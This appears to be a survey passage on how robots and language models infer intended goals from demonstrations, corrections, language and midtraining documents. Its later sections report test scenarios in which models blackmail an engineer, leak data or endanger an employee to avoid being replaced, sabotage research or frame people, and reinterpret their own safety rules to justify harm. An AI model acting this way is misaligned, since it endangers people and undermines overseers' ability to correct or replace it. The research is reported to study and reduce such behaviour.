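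When it taught by demonstration, the algorithm needed only 4.3 plain grids on average, or 5.5 lava grids. With emergency stops, it needed 12 lava grids, and the average regret across all 50 lava grids was still 0.188, compared with zero for the other signals.

The best signal also depends on the task. In the lava grids, emergency stops worked better than comparisons when the teacher chose signals at random. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random paths often touched about the same amount of lava.

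These results show what an ideal teacher could achieve, since the simulated teacher knows the true weights and makes no mistakes. Its corrections are whole improved paths, so they don't include the accidental twist that a real push can give a mug. The study didn't test language, which a teacher could use to name a feature that none of the available environments isolates.

### Watching the same person in two environments

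Larian and colleagues' teacher gives a limited number of signals in each environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a learner that knows everything a person would do in an environment, and assume that the person follows the exponential rule.

Even then, one environment isn't enough. With 100 positions and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The person's behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each position must add up to one. The missing number for each position is how much the person values being there, including everything that could follow. Without it, the learner can't tell whether she goes somewhere because she likes it or because of where it leads, which is a form of reason ambiguity.

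Demonstrations in a second environment can supply the missing numbers if actions have different effects there, or if the person discounts later rewards at a different rate. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the demonstrations determine the reward function except for a constant added to every reward.

For example, the two reward functions that explained the user's coffee route equally well both gave 8 points for a delivery past the laptop. One gave 10 for a delivery past the person, while the other gave 9 just for reaching the position beside the person. With a discount factor of 0.9, the user passes the person 86% of the time under either function.

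Now suppose she is in a hurry, and her discount factor drops to 0.5. Under the first function, the routes are worth 5 and 4 points, so she passes the person 73% of the time. Under the second, they are worth 9 and 4, so she passes the person more than 99% of the time. A robot that sees her both relaxed and in a hurry can tell which function is right, if it knows her discount factor in each case.

Some pairs of environments leave the ambiguity unresolved. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens if potential shaping in each environment can turn the true reward function into the same wrong one. Cao and colleagues also point out that if two environments differ only slightly, small errors in estimating the person's behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

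A learner that can design its own environments may not need many. Amin and Singh give an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, so going from a thousand positions to a million would at most double their bound. However, someone would have to build each environment and get the person to act in it.

### Training where the goals come apart

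The designers of a reinforcement learning system choose which situations it trains in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to make that choice when the designers don't know which wrong goal the system might learn.

In one task studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is worth 1 point and is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner still averages about 0.99 points, which may be good enough for training to stop. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

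*Minimax regret* training aims to minimise the mouse's largest shortfall from the best possible score in any maze. A second program searches for the mazes where the shortfall is largest and trains the mouse on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it will face more mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner. In theory, a mouse whose largest shortfall is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable will have an average shortfall of at most 0.02 in any later mixture of mazes that the second program could have chosen.

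The researchers compared this approach with ordinary training on three tasks, varying the share of mazes in which the right and wrong goals required different behaviour. In the corner task, ordinary training needed about 10%, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. Ordinary training also needed about 10% in the task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in the task where the cheese was usually on a dish. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough.

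The strongest regret-based method could edit mazes and was given the best possible score for each. It remained robust in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But designers usually have to estimate the best possible score. In the task with keys and chests, high scores were hard to reach by chance, so estimates based on past attempts were unreliable. When the maze-editing method used these estimates, it did worse than ordinary training.

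If none of the training mazes separates the goals, choosing among them can't help, so the second program must be able to create mazes that do. The reward must also be correct in the unusual mazes, which designers are most likely to have overlooked.

### Showing and doing

Human teachers change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a lesson on even numbers. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but they suggest that the lesson is about the number 2. The examples 2, 18 and 202 make the intended idea much clearer.

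In the main experiment, 58 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Half the participants only had to do the task, and the other half also had to show a partner which colours were safe. Those only doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing a partner visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

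This made their goal easier to infer, even for a standard algorithm that assumed they were just doing the task rather than teaching it.

People learned more from showing too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, gave new participants 464 demonstrations of this task, apparently from the same 58 people. The odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate had a smaller effect, making the odds 1.14 times as high. If observers would otherwise get 70% of the colours right, showing would raise this to about 78%, and telling them would raise it to about 73%.

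### Mistaking a user for a teacher

A robot could also try to use that knowledge. Brown and Niekum built a learner that looks for a goal under which the demonstrations would be both good behaviour and good lessons. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. But their own algorithm had chosen the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption that they were good lessons was correct.

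*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about whether the user is teaching it. Suppose the robot knows that it may use the pavement and thinks there is a 50% chance that it may also walk on the grass. It then sees the user take the pavement. If the robot assumes she is just going somewhere, she would be equally likely to take either route when grass is allowed, so its estimate that grass is allowed falls to 33%. If it assumes she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that this is allowed, so its estimate falls to zero.

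If the robot mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though the person may just have happened to take the pavement. Mistaking a lesson for an ordinary walk leaves the robot less confident than it could be, but its best guess is still right.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share the same goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is just doing the task. This holds for any task, and it follows from two comparisons. A *literal* robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because a teacher chooses actions that help such a robot. With someone who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects a lesson, because the literal robot's assumption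 is correct.

The proof assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured tiles. As predicted, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the other robot was with people who weren't. The literal robot also did slightly better than the other when both learned from people who were teaching, but this difference wasn't significant.

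One reason may be that some people who had to teach behaved as if they were just doing the task. The model of teaching fit only 70% of them better than the model of doing. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a lesson fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot that expected a lesson would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

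Milli and Dragan show that a model of how people teach can predict their actions more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. They suggest that designers might do better to help people teach, perhaps by building simpler robots whose inferences people can anticipate.

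## Does combining signals help robots learn the intended goal?

Most of the robots discussed so far learned from one kind of signal at a time. But a user who guides a robot arm around her laptop can also tell it what to avoid, and push it if it later gets too close. *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) gives an example in which two signals together identify a goal that neither could identify alone. A red cube, a green cube and a green cuboid are on a table, and an instructor tells a robot to "grasp the cube". When the robot reaches for the red cube, the instructor adds, "Actually, the green." Only the green cube fits both the instruction, which could mean either cube, and the correction, which could mean either green object.

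They trained a simulated robot to follow such corrections, which a program provided. With two objects on the table, the robot could succeed just by switching to the other one. With three, it had to combine the two messages, and when the task was to push an object, it needed millions of practice steps before the corrections helped much.

### Counting the goals that are left

The right goal has to fit every signal, so combining signals can't leave more possible goals than the most informative signal would leave by itself.

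Suppose the user has one of the 242 possible preferences about how to carry the mug. She says "Stay away", which fits any preference that involves keeping the mug away from at least one thing. She then guides the arm along the path that swings away from the laptop and towards the person. Later she pushes the arm lower, which brings the mug closer to the table and changes nothing else.

| Signals | Goals left |
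|---|---|
| "Stay away" | 195 |
| Guided path | 161 |
| Push | 161 |
| "Stay away" and guided path | 126 |
| All three | 72 |

The argument for combining signals assumes that the signals are ambiguous in different ways, that the robot interprets each one correctly, and that the right goal is among the candidates.

A second signal adds nothing if it leaves the same ambiguity as the first. If the user had said "Stay away from the laptop", 81 goals would have remained possible. The guided path fits all 81, so it would not have ruled any out. The push concerns the table, so it would still have narrowed the goals to 54.

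A misinterpreted signal is worse than a redundant one. Suppose the user wants the mug away from the laptop and close to her, but the robot takes "Stay away" to mean "Stay away from me". That leaves 81 possible goals, which the guided path reduces to 27 and the push to 18. That is fewer than the 72 the robot would have had left if it had understood her, but the right goal is no longer among them.

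More signals of the same kind can't bring it back. If she pushes the arm closer to herself and changes nothing else, none of the 18 goals will fit. The robot will then at least have evidence that it misread a signal, though not of which one.

### When signals conflict

A robot that works with probabilities may not notice such a contradiction, because the probabilities it assigns to possible goals always add up to 100%, even when the signals conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. Either way, a robot that takes both signals at face value has misread at least one of them.

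They warn that multiplying the likelihoods can then give a meaningless result. Suppose a robot considers three possibilities: Alice prefers toast, she prefers cake, or she doesn't care. Her statement has a likelihood of 0.99 if she prefers toast, 0.001 if she prefers cake and 0.1 if she doesn't care. Her choice has a likelihood of 0.001 if she prefers toast, 0.99 if she prefers cake and 0.1 if she doesn't care. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, the robot ends up 83% sure that she doesn't care, although neither signal suggests this by itself.

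Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that a robot should consider a wider range of goals when its evidence conflicts. In another of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The best of the four available flights depends on how she weighs time against money.

| How much an hour matters to her | Best flight |
|---|---|
| Nine times as much as a dollar | $9, 1 hour |
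| Twice as much as a dollar | $6, 2 hours |
| As much as a dollar | $2, 5 hours |
| One-ninth as much as a dollar | $1, 9 hours |

Suppose a traveler's words point to the first flight and her past choices point to the last. An assistant should also consider that she may want a trade-off between the two, and ask her before it books. The second signal should leave it less certain about what she wants than the first alone would have. It can still act on anything the two signals agree about, but it may then act wrongly if both are wrong in the same way.

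Sometimes a person makes it clear which signal to drop. Röder and Eppe consider an instructor who says "reach the red cube" by mistake and then, "No, sorry, I mean the green cube." Nothing on the table is both red and green, so the robot has to replace part of the instruction with the correction.

More often, the robot has to judge how much to trust each kind of signal. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, estimating a person's reliability helped a robot learn from someone who was short-sighted, but not from someone who was too optimistic about outcomes. With real people, these estimates were especially helpful when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

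### Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a mixture of signals teaches a robot arm more than the same number of signals of one kind. Their robot has no list of features. A neural network learns to score whatever the person provided above some alternatives:

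- For a demonstration, the alternatives are randomly bent versions of the same path.
- For a correction, they are the piece of the path that the person replaced and bent versions of the new piece.
- For a comparison, the alternative is the path that the person rejected.

This assumes that a correction shows the right way to do that part of the task, not just a better way.

Simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee either close to a table or away from a laptop. Each person gave six signals, either all of one kind, three each of two kinds, or two each of all three kinds. The arm lost significantly less reward when it received all three kinds than when it received only one or two.

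Part of this advantage may have come from timing. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot started learning, but they made corrections after seeing what it had learned. Corrections alone also worked better than a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, so variety of feedback wasn't the only thing that mattered.

Fifteen real people then taught the arm one of three tasks. With two signals of each kind, the new method outperformed two of the three existing methods on every task, and all three when the task was to keep away from the user. But the methods differed in how they learned as well as in which signals they used, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining signals.

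Mehta and Losey also tested a case where the right goal wasn't among the candidates. They simulated 500 people whose goals depended on three features: the arm's height above a table and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A method given all three features learned more accurately than the neural network. When one feature was missing, the method became less accurate with more answers and ended up behind the neural network, because it treated each answer as evidence about the other two features.

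### Marking what matters

Mehta and Losey's signals all concern paths. Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues published in November 2025, combines demonstrations with language in three steps.

The first step uses a language model, GPT-5, to clarify vague instructions. The model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It then generates a more specific instruction that would explain why the user didn't take the shortest path. If she said "Stay away" and her path swings away from the table, she probably meant "Stay away from the table." If several instructions fit, the model returns all of them.

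Next, another language model, GPT-4o, marks which parts of the scene matter for the clarified instruction. The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, which include the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. For "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

Finally, the robot learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations without reacting to the irrelevant numbers. During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalizes the robot if its reward changes when it shouldn't:

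penalty = λ · Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(scene with number j changed) − r(scene)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to explaining the demonstrations. Suppose the robot gives a scene a reward of 3.0, and a small change in the person's position raises this to 3.4. The penalty for that change is 0.4λ if the person is irrelevant and zero if the person is relevant.

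A simpler method would delete the numbers marked irrelevant, but then a single wrong mark could hide something the robot needs. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. In the experiments, deletion worked poorly when a language model did the marking, but the penalty still worked.

The researchers trained the robot on 40 of the 242 simulated preferences, then trained it further on 30 others. They tested how often it could tell which of two new paths a user would prefer. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that used the same instructions without marking what was relevant. The earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

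For the test of vague instructions, each simulated user cared about one thing, such as being far from the laptop. The instruction left out either the object ("Stay close") or what to do about it ("Table"). GPT-5's clarifications included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. They also improved the marking:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
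|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification therefore removed many irrelevant numbers, but also a few relevant ones. On preferences that the robot hadn't trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions chose the better path 21.4% more often than the earlier method with vague ones. This gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained the robot on the most accurate set.

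They then tested the robot on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. Without further training, the paths it selected lost 44.8% less reward than those selected by the earlier method. With perfect marking, the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's mistakes reduced the improvement. The experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had assigned, which may be easier to interpret than what people want in their own homes.

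### Averaging six kinds of feedback

Combining more kinds of signals doesn't always help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons between two such types. They did this in ten environments, made up of six tasks in which a simulated body, such as a running cheetah, had to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

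In one study, researchers trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback. Descriptions and comparisons between types of situation usually worked best, although demonstrations were better for teaching a simulated swimmer. The researchers then combined the models by averaging their predicted rewards, sometimes giving more weight to the models that were more certain.

The combination matched the best single type of feedback for the cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In an earlier trial with the cheetah, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the least useful type in that trial, and adding them to a combination usually made it perform worse.

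This doesn't contradict the argument for combining signals, which assumes the robot looks for a reward function that explains both kinds of feedback. Averaging two models' scores doesn't rule out any reward functions, and a model that has learned little can outweigh one that has learned a lot. Suppose the better model gives a good path 4 points and a bad path 2, while the poorer one gives them 0 and 5. The averages are 2 and 3.5, so the robot takes the bad path.

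Metz and colleagues also found that a robot can perform well without learning the true reward function. In the environment with a humanoid body, rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true ones poorly but produced behaviour nearly as good as an expert's. The researchers tested this behaviour only in the training environment, so the results don't show what behaviour those rewards would produce in other environments.

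### Instructions, demonstrations and typed corrections

Some newer systems use each signal for a different purpose. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which starts from an instruction and then learns from both demonstrations and corrections. The corrections are typed, so they are closer to further instructions than to physical pushes. FLEX uses the corrections to determine which features matter and the demonstrations to determine how much each one matters.

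Suppose a user asks a robot for coffee, sees its arm pass over her laptop, and types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first adds the distance from the laptop to the robot's list of features. It then broadens this feature to the distance from any electronic device, and finally removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from a bowl.

In a simple simulation that required all three steps, FLEX earned 99% of the possible reward, where 0% is the worst possible behaviour. A system that could only add features earned 69%, and one that could only remove them earned 83%. A system that asked the language model to rewrite the whole list at once earned 78%.

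Twelve people then typed series of five corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX as better at understanding what they meant than systems that could only add or only remove features. When the researchers combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended goal by the end of each series. But the researchers chose the goals, and most people would find them sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

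This matters because FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to broaden a feature. In the earlier calculation with six goals, the robot couldn't determine whether the user wanted to protect her laptop or all electronics. FLEX would probably choose all electronics, which is a reasonable guess but isn't based on anything she has shown. If her phone is waterproof, the arm would then take unnecessary detours around it. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about trade-offs. If she types "Stay even further away from the laptop", it learns only that the laptop matters, which it had already learned.

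A robot can also ask about what its demonstrations left open. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the user always keeps the mug upright but carries it at many different heights, she may not care about height, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The robot tells her in words that it is unsure about height and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, the robot learned the intended reward function better with these requests than with random requests or no specific requests.

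## Do written reasons settle what a language model learns from demonstrations?

Developers of language models also combine words with examples. They train a model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should behave. These conversations are demonstrations, and they leave some of the same ambiguity as a guided path. If the assistant refuses to falsify a record, the reason could be honesty or the risk of getting caught.

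One way to reduce this ambiguity is *midtraining*, which means training the model on documents after pretraining and before training it on the example conversations. The documents can explain what the developer wants and why. In 2026, several groups tested how far such explanations determine what a model learns from demonstrations.

### Two values from the same cheeses

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses example conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like cream cheese.

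The researchers wrote two model specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a preference for American culture. They generated many documents discussing each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each set. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

Afterwards, the first model preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations had mentioned none of these subjects, so the difference must have come from the documents.

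The conversations still mattered, because models trained only on the documents showed these values less often. The conversations fit both values equally well, so they couldn't help a model choose between them. But they may have shown that the assistant acts on the value the documents described.

### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

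The specification for this test explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations in which an assistant followed the specification. None involved using tools or acting alone.

Before this training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 68% of the time and its newer Qwen3-32B 54% of the time. Training on the documents and then the demonstrations lowered the rates to 5% and 7%. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone lowered them nearly as much. With demonstrations alone, the rates were still 48% and 14%, even when the demonstrations included the assistant's written reasoning.

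The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Qwen2.5 trained with the documents did about as well as Qwen2.5 trained without them on 40 times as many demonstrations. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 trained without the documents did nearly as well as Qwen3 trained with them. Both versions then had misalignment rates close to zero, so the test was too easy to show which was better. The researchers also trained only one model for each amount of data.

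The specification and the test both dealt with self-preservation. The results therefore show that a model can carry a lesson from conversation into action, but not that it would apply the lesson to a different kind of temptation.

### Explaining the rules or adding more

Someone writing a specification can use extra space to explain the rules or to add more of them. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the models received the same amount of training on each specification.

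Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found what they call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

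Policy misuse exploits the fact that readers often disagree about what a rule covers. Giving the reason for a rule can count against many bad readings that nobody thought to list, not just the one that a subrule can exclude. For example, a rule against endangering people is hard to use as an excuse for endangering an employee if the model has also learned why the rule exists.

This is only one comparison, with five rules and one family of tests. It doesn't show that reasons help a model weigh two good aims against each other.

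### Good conduct with and without reasons

Reasons can also appear in the demonstrations themselves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests found that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted by itself and used tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It seemed to have learned how Claude behaves in a chat, which left open how an AI should behave elsewhere, a case of scope ambiguity.

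The researchers first tried demonstrating good conduct in situations like the tests. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

They then generated new responses to the same kind of situation, this time instructing the model that wrote them to do things like oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. In one new transcript, it considered altering performance data from an unfair comparison between systems, but noted that this would be falsification and planned to argue openly against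 the comparison instead. Training on the best set of this kind reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

A third kind of training data worked even better for its size. In these conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant, which never has to resist temptation itself, gives advice based on Claude's constitution.

| Added training | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
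| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

The last row is for a step where Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Leaving this step out removed most of the benefit. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so we can't tell from this result how much the reasons contributed. The comparison between 15% and 3% is better evidence, because the assistant avoided the unethical action in both sets. But the added instruction may have changed its conduct in other ways, such as making it more open about its objections.

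Training on the advice conversations also carried over better to other situations. Of the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best in a broader automated audit. Direct training on cases like the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but did not improve the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this direct training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

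Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they narrated the character's thoughts as well as its actions. The researchers aren't sure whether narrating the thoughts mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

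After this training, the models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. A model can therefore learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

### When 2% of the examples disagree

In these experiments, the demonstrations always agreed with the documents, but real training data contains mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples contradict the documents.

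The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which ignores cost and ranks qualified crews by a fixed list of criteria, starting with which crew has had the fewest voyages that year. Or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crews. The researchers trained some models on documents about clerks that follow the charter and others on documents about clerks that maximise profit.

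All the models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on cases where the motives called for different crews. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, usually followed the motive in its documents. But replacing 164 of the demonstrations with examples that favoured the other motive reversed this.

| Documents | Behaviour measured | All 8,192 examples ambiguous | 164 examples replaced |
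|---|---|---|---|
| About following the charter | Chose the charter's crew | 90% | 13% |
| About maximising profit | Chose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The reversal was much stronger for the model with charter documents. Smaller models were also sensitive to contrary examples, and much more midtraining didn't fix this.

A learner that used Bayes' rule would also have switched from the charter to profit. The ambiguous examples fit both motives, so they wouldn't affect its beliefs. Suppose it starts 99% sure that the clerk should follow the charter, and that each contrary example is nine times as likely if the clerk should maximise profit. Three contrary examples would reduce its belief in the charter to 12%. To keep following the charter after 164 of them, it would have to treat them all as errors that happen to favour the cheapest crew.

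The result therefore shows that documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous demonstrations, but may not protect it from demonstrations that favor the wrong interpretation. It doesn't show that the model learned badly from its examples. A small share of examples was enough to undo what the model had learned from 190 million tokens of documents. That share was similar to the one in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of the levels corrected most of the agent's mistake.

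The contrary examples also changed how the model weighed one aim against another. A model trained on charter documents and ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew even as the researchers raised that crew's price. After the 164 replacements, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

Asking the model about its motives would not have revealed the change. With or without the contrary examples, the model trained on charter documents could recite the charter and was about equally likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit.

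### Rules without demonstrations

Documents could be especially useful for behaviour that developers can't demonstrate, such as how to act in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Baines and colleagues tested this by dividing the charter into seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations used only five. This time, every demonstration followed the charter.

The models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, from 26% to 37%. Even with the documents, both models often broke those two clauses.

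Some of the documents included examples of clerks applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. So part of the improvement had come from demonstrations inside the documents rather than from the explanation.

A second experiment used Python 4, an invented version of the Python programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The demonstrations showed four of its unusual rules, and another four appeared only in the documents. As training on the demonstrations continued, models of every size used the undemonstrated rules less, which surprised the researchers. The models may have treated a rule's absence from hundreds of solutions as a sign that it didn't apply, much as a child may conclude that a toy does only the one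 thing her teacher showed her.

These results are hard to compare with the cheese experiment. A single value such as affordability may be easier to extend to new cases than a list of arbitrary clauses, because a model can't infer one clause from the others. The charter is loosely based on egalitarian principles, but a clerk who knew that still couldn't work out how to break every tie. Baines and colleagues also ran most versions of their experiments only once, and they note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

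### What lasts through later training

After the demonstrations, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, the documents had much less effect. The charter documents made a Gemma 4 model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter after ambiguous demonstrations, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task with no written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, the model usually chose the cheapest crew whichever documents it had read.

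A version that reasoned before answering followed the charter somewhat more often at first, but this advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. Its reasoning often mentioned the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents, before it chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Kutasov and colleagues had found the opposite in experiments with a small Claude model, where the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning and the model continued to improve. But they chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which was also a goal of the constitution. In the trading task, by contrast, the cheapest crew always earned the reward, so nothing in the later training favoured following the charter.

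OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives an example of later training with no safety component. The researchers used a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs behave well, another on documents in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, programming and other subjects.

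On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. On most conversational tests, those two models behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third model. When the models acted as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the benefit probably doesn't come from the reasons in them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made alignment more prominent to the model.

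However, this experiment tested documents without later demonstrations of good conduct. In Li and colleagues' tests, documents alone were also much less effective than documents combined with demonstrations.

The subject of later training also seems to matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had acquired in midtraining, while training it to write code preserved that compassion. This held for two datasets and two training methods.

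By December 2026, Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models for about a year. That month, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from a team that studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, not the result of a particular experiment, but it suggests that the improvements of May had not solved the general problem. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

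### An instruction attached to each example

Attaching an explanation to demonstrations can also change what a model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capital letters when answering questions on other subjects.

The researchers then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they used the same questions and answers with an instruction about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

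If infants really do reason about why an adult uses her head, the instruction works somewhat like the blanket in the lamp experiment. Both give another reason for the behaviour, which makes it weaker evidence of a general habit. In a language model, though, the mechanism is probably simpler. Training changes a model more when the model had given the example a low probability.

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number for its tendency to answer in Spanish rather than English. Each Spanish example pushes this number up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave Spanish. Without an instruction, p might be 1%, so the push is 0.99. With the instruction, p might be 99%, so the push is 0.01. The model then learns almost nothing about Spanish from the examples, but it still learns to use capital letters because it had given them a low probability.

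The same reasoning suggests that an instruction to behave badly should strengthen the lesson from examples of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training a model on well-behaved responses reduced later misbehaviour more when the model was first told to stop at nothing to achieve its goals.

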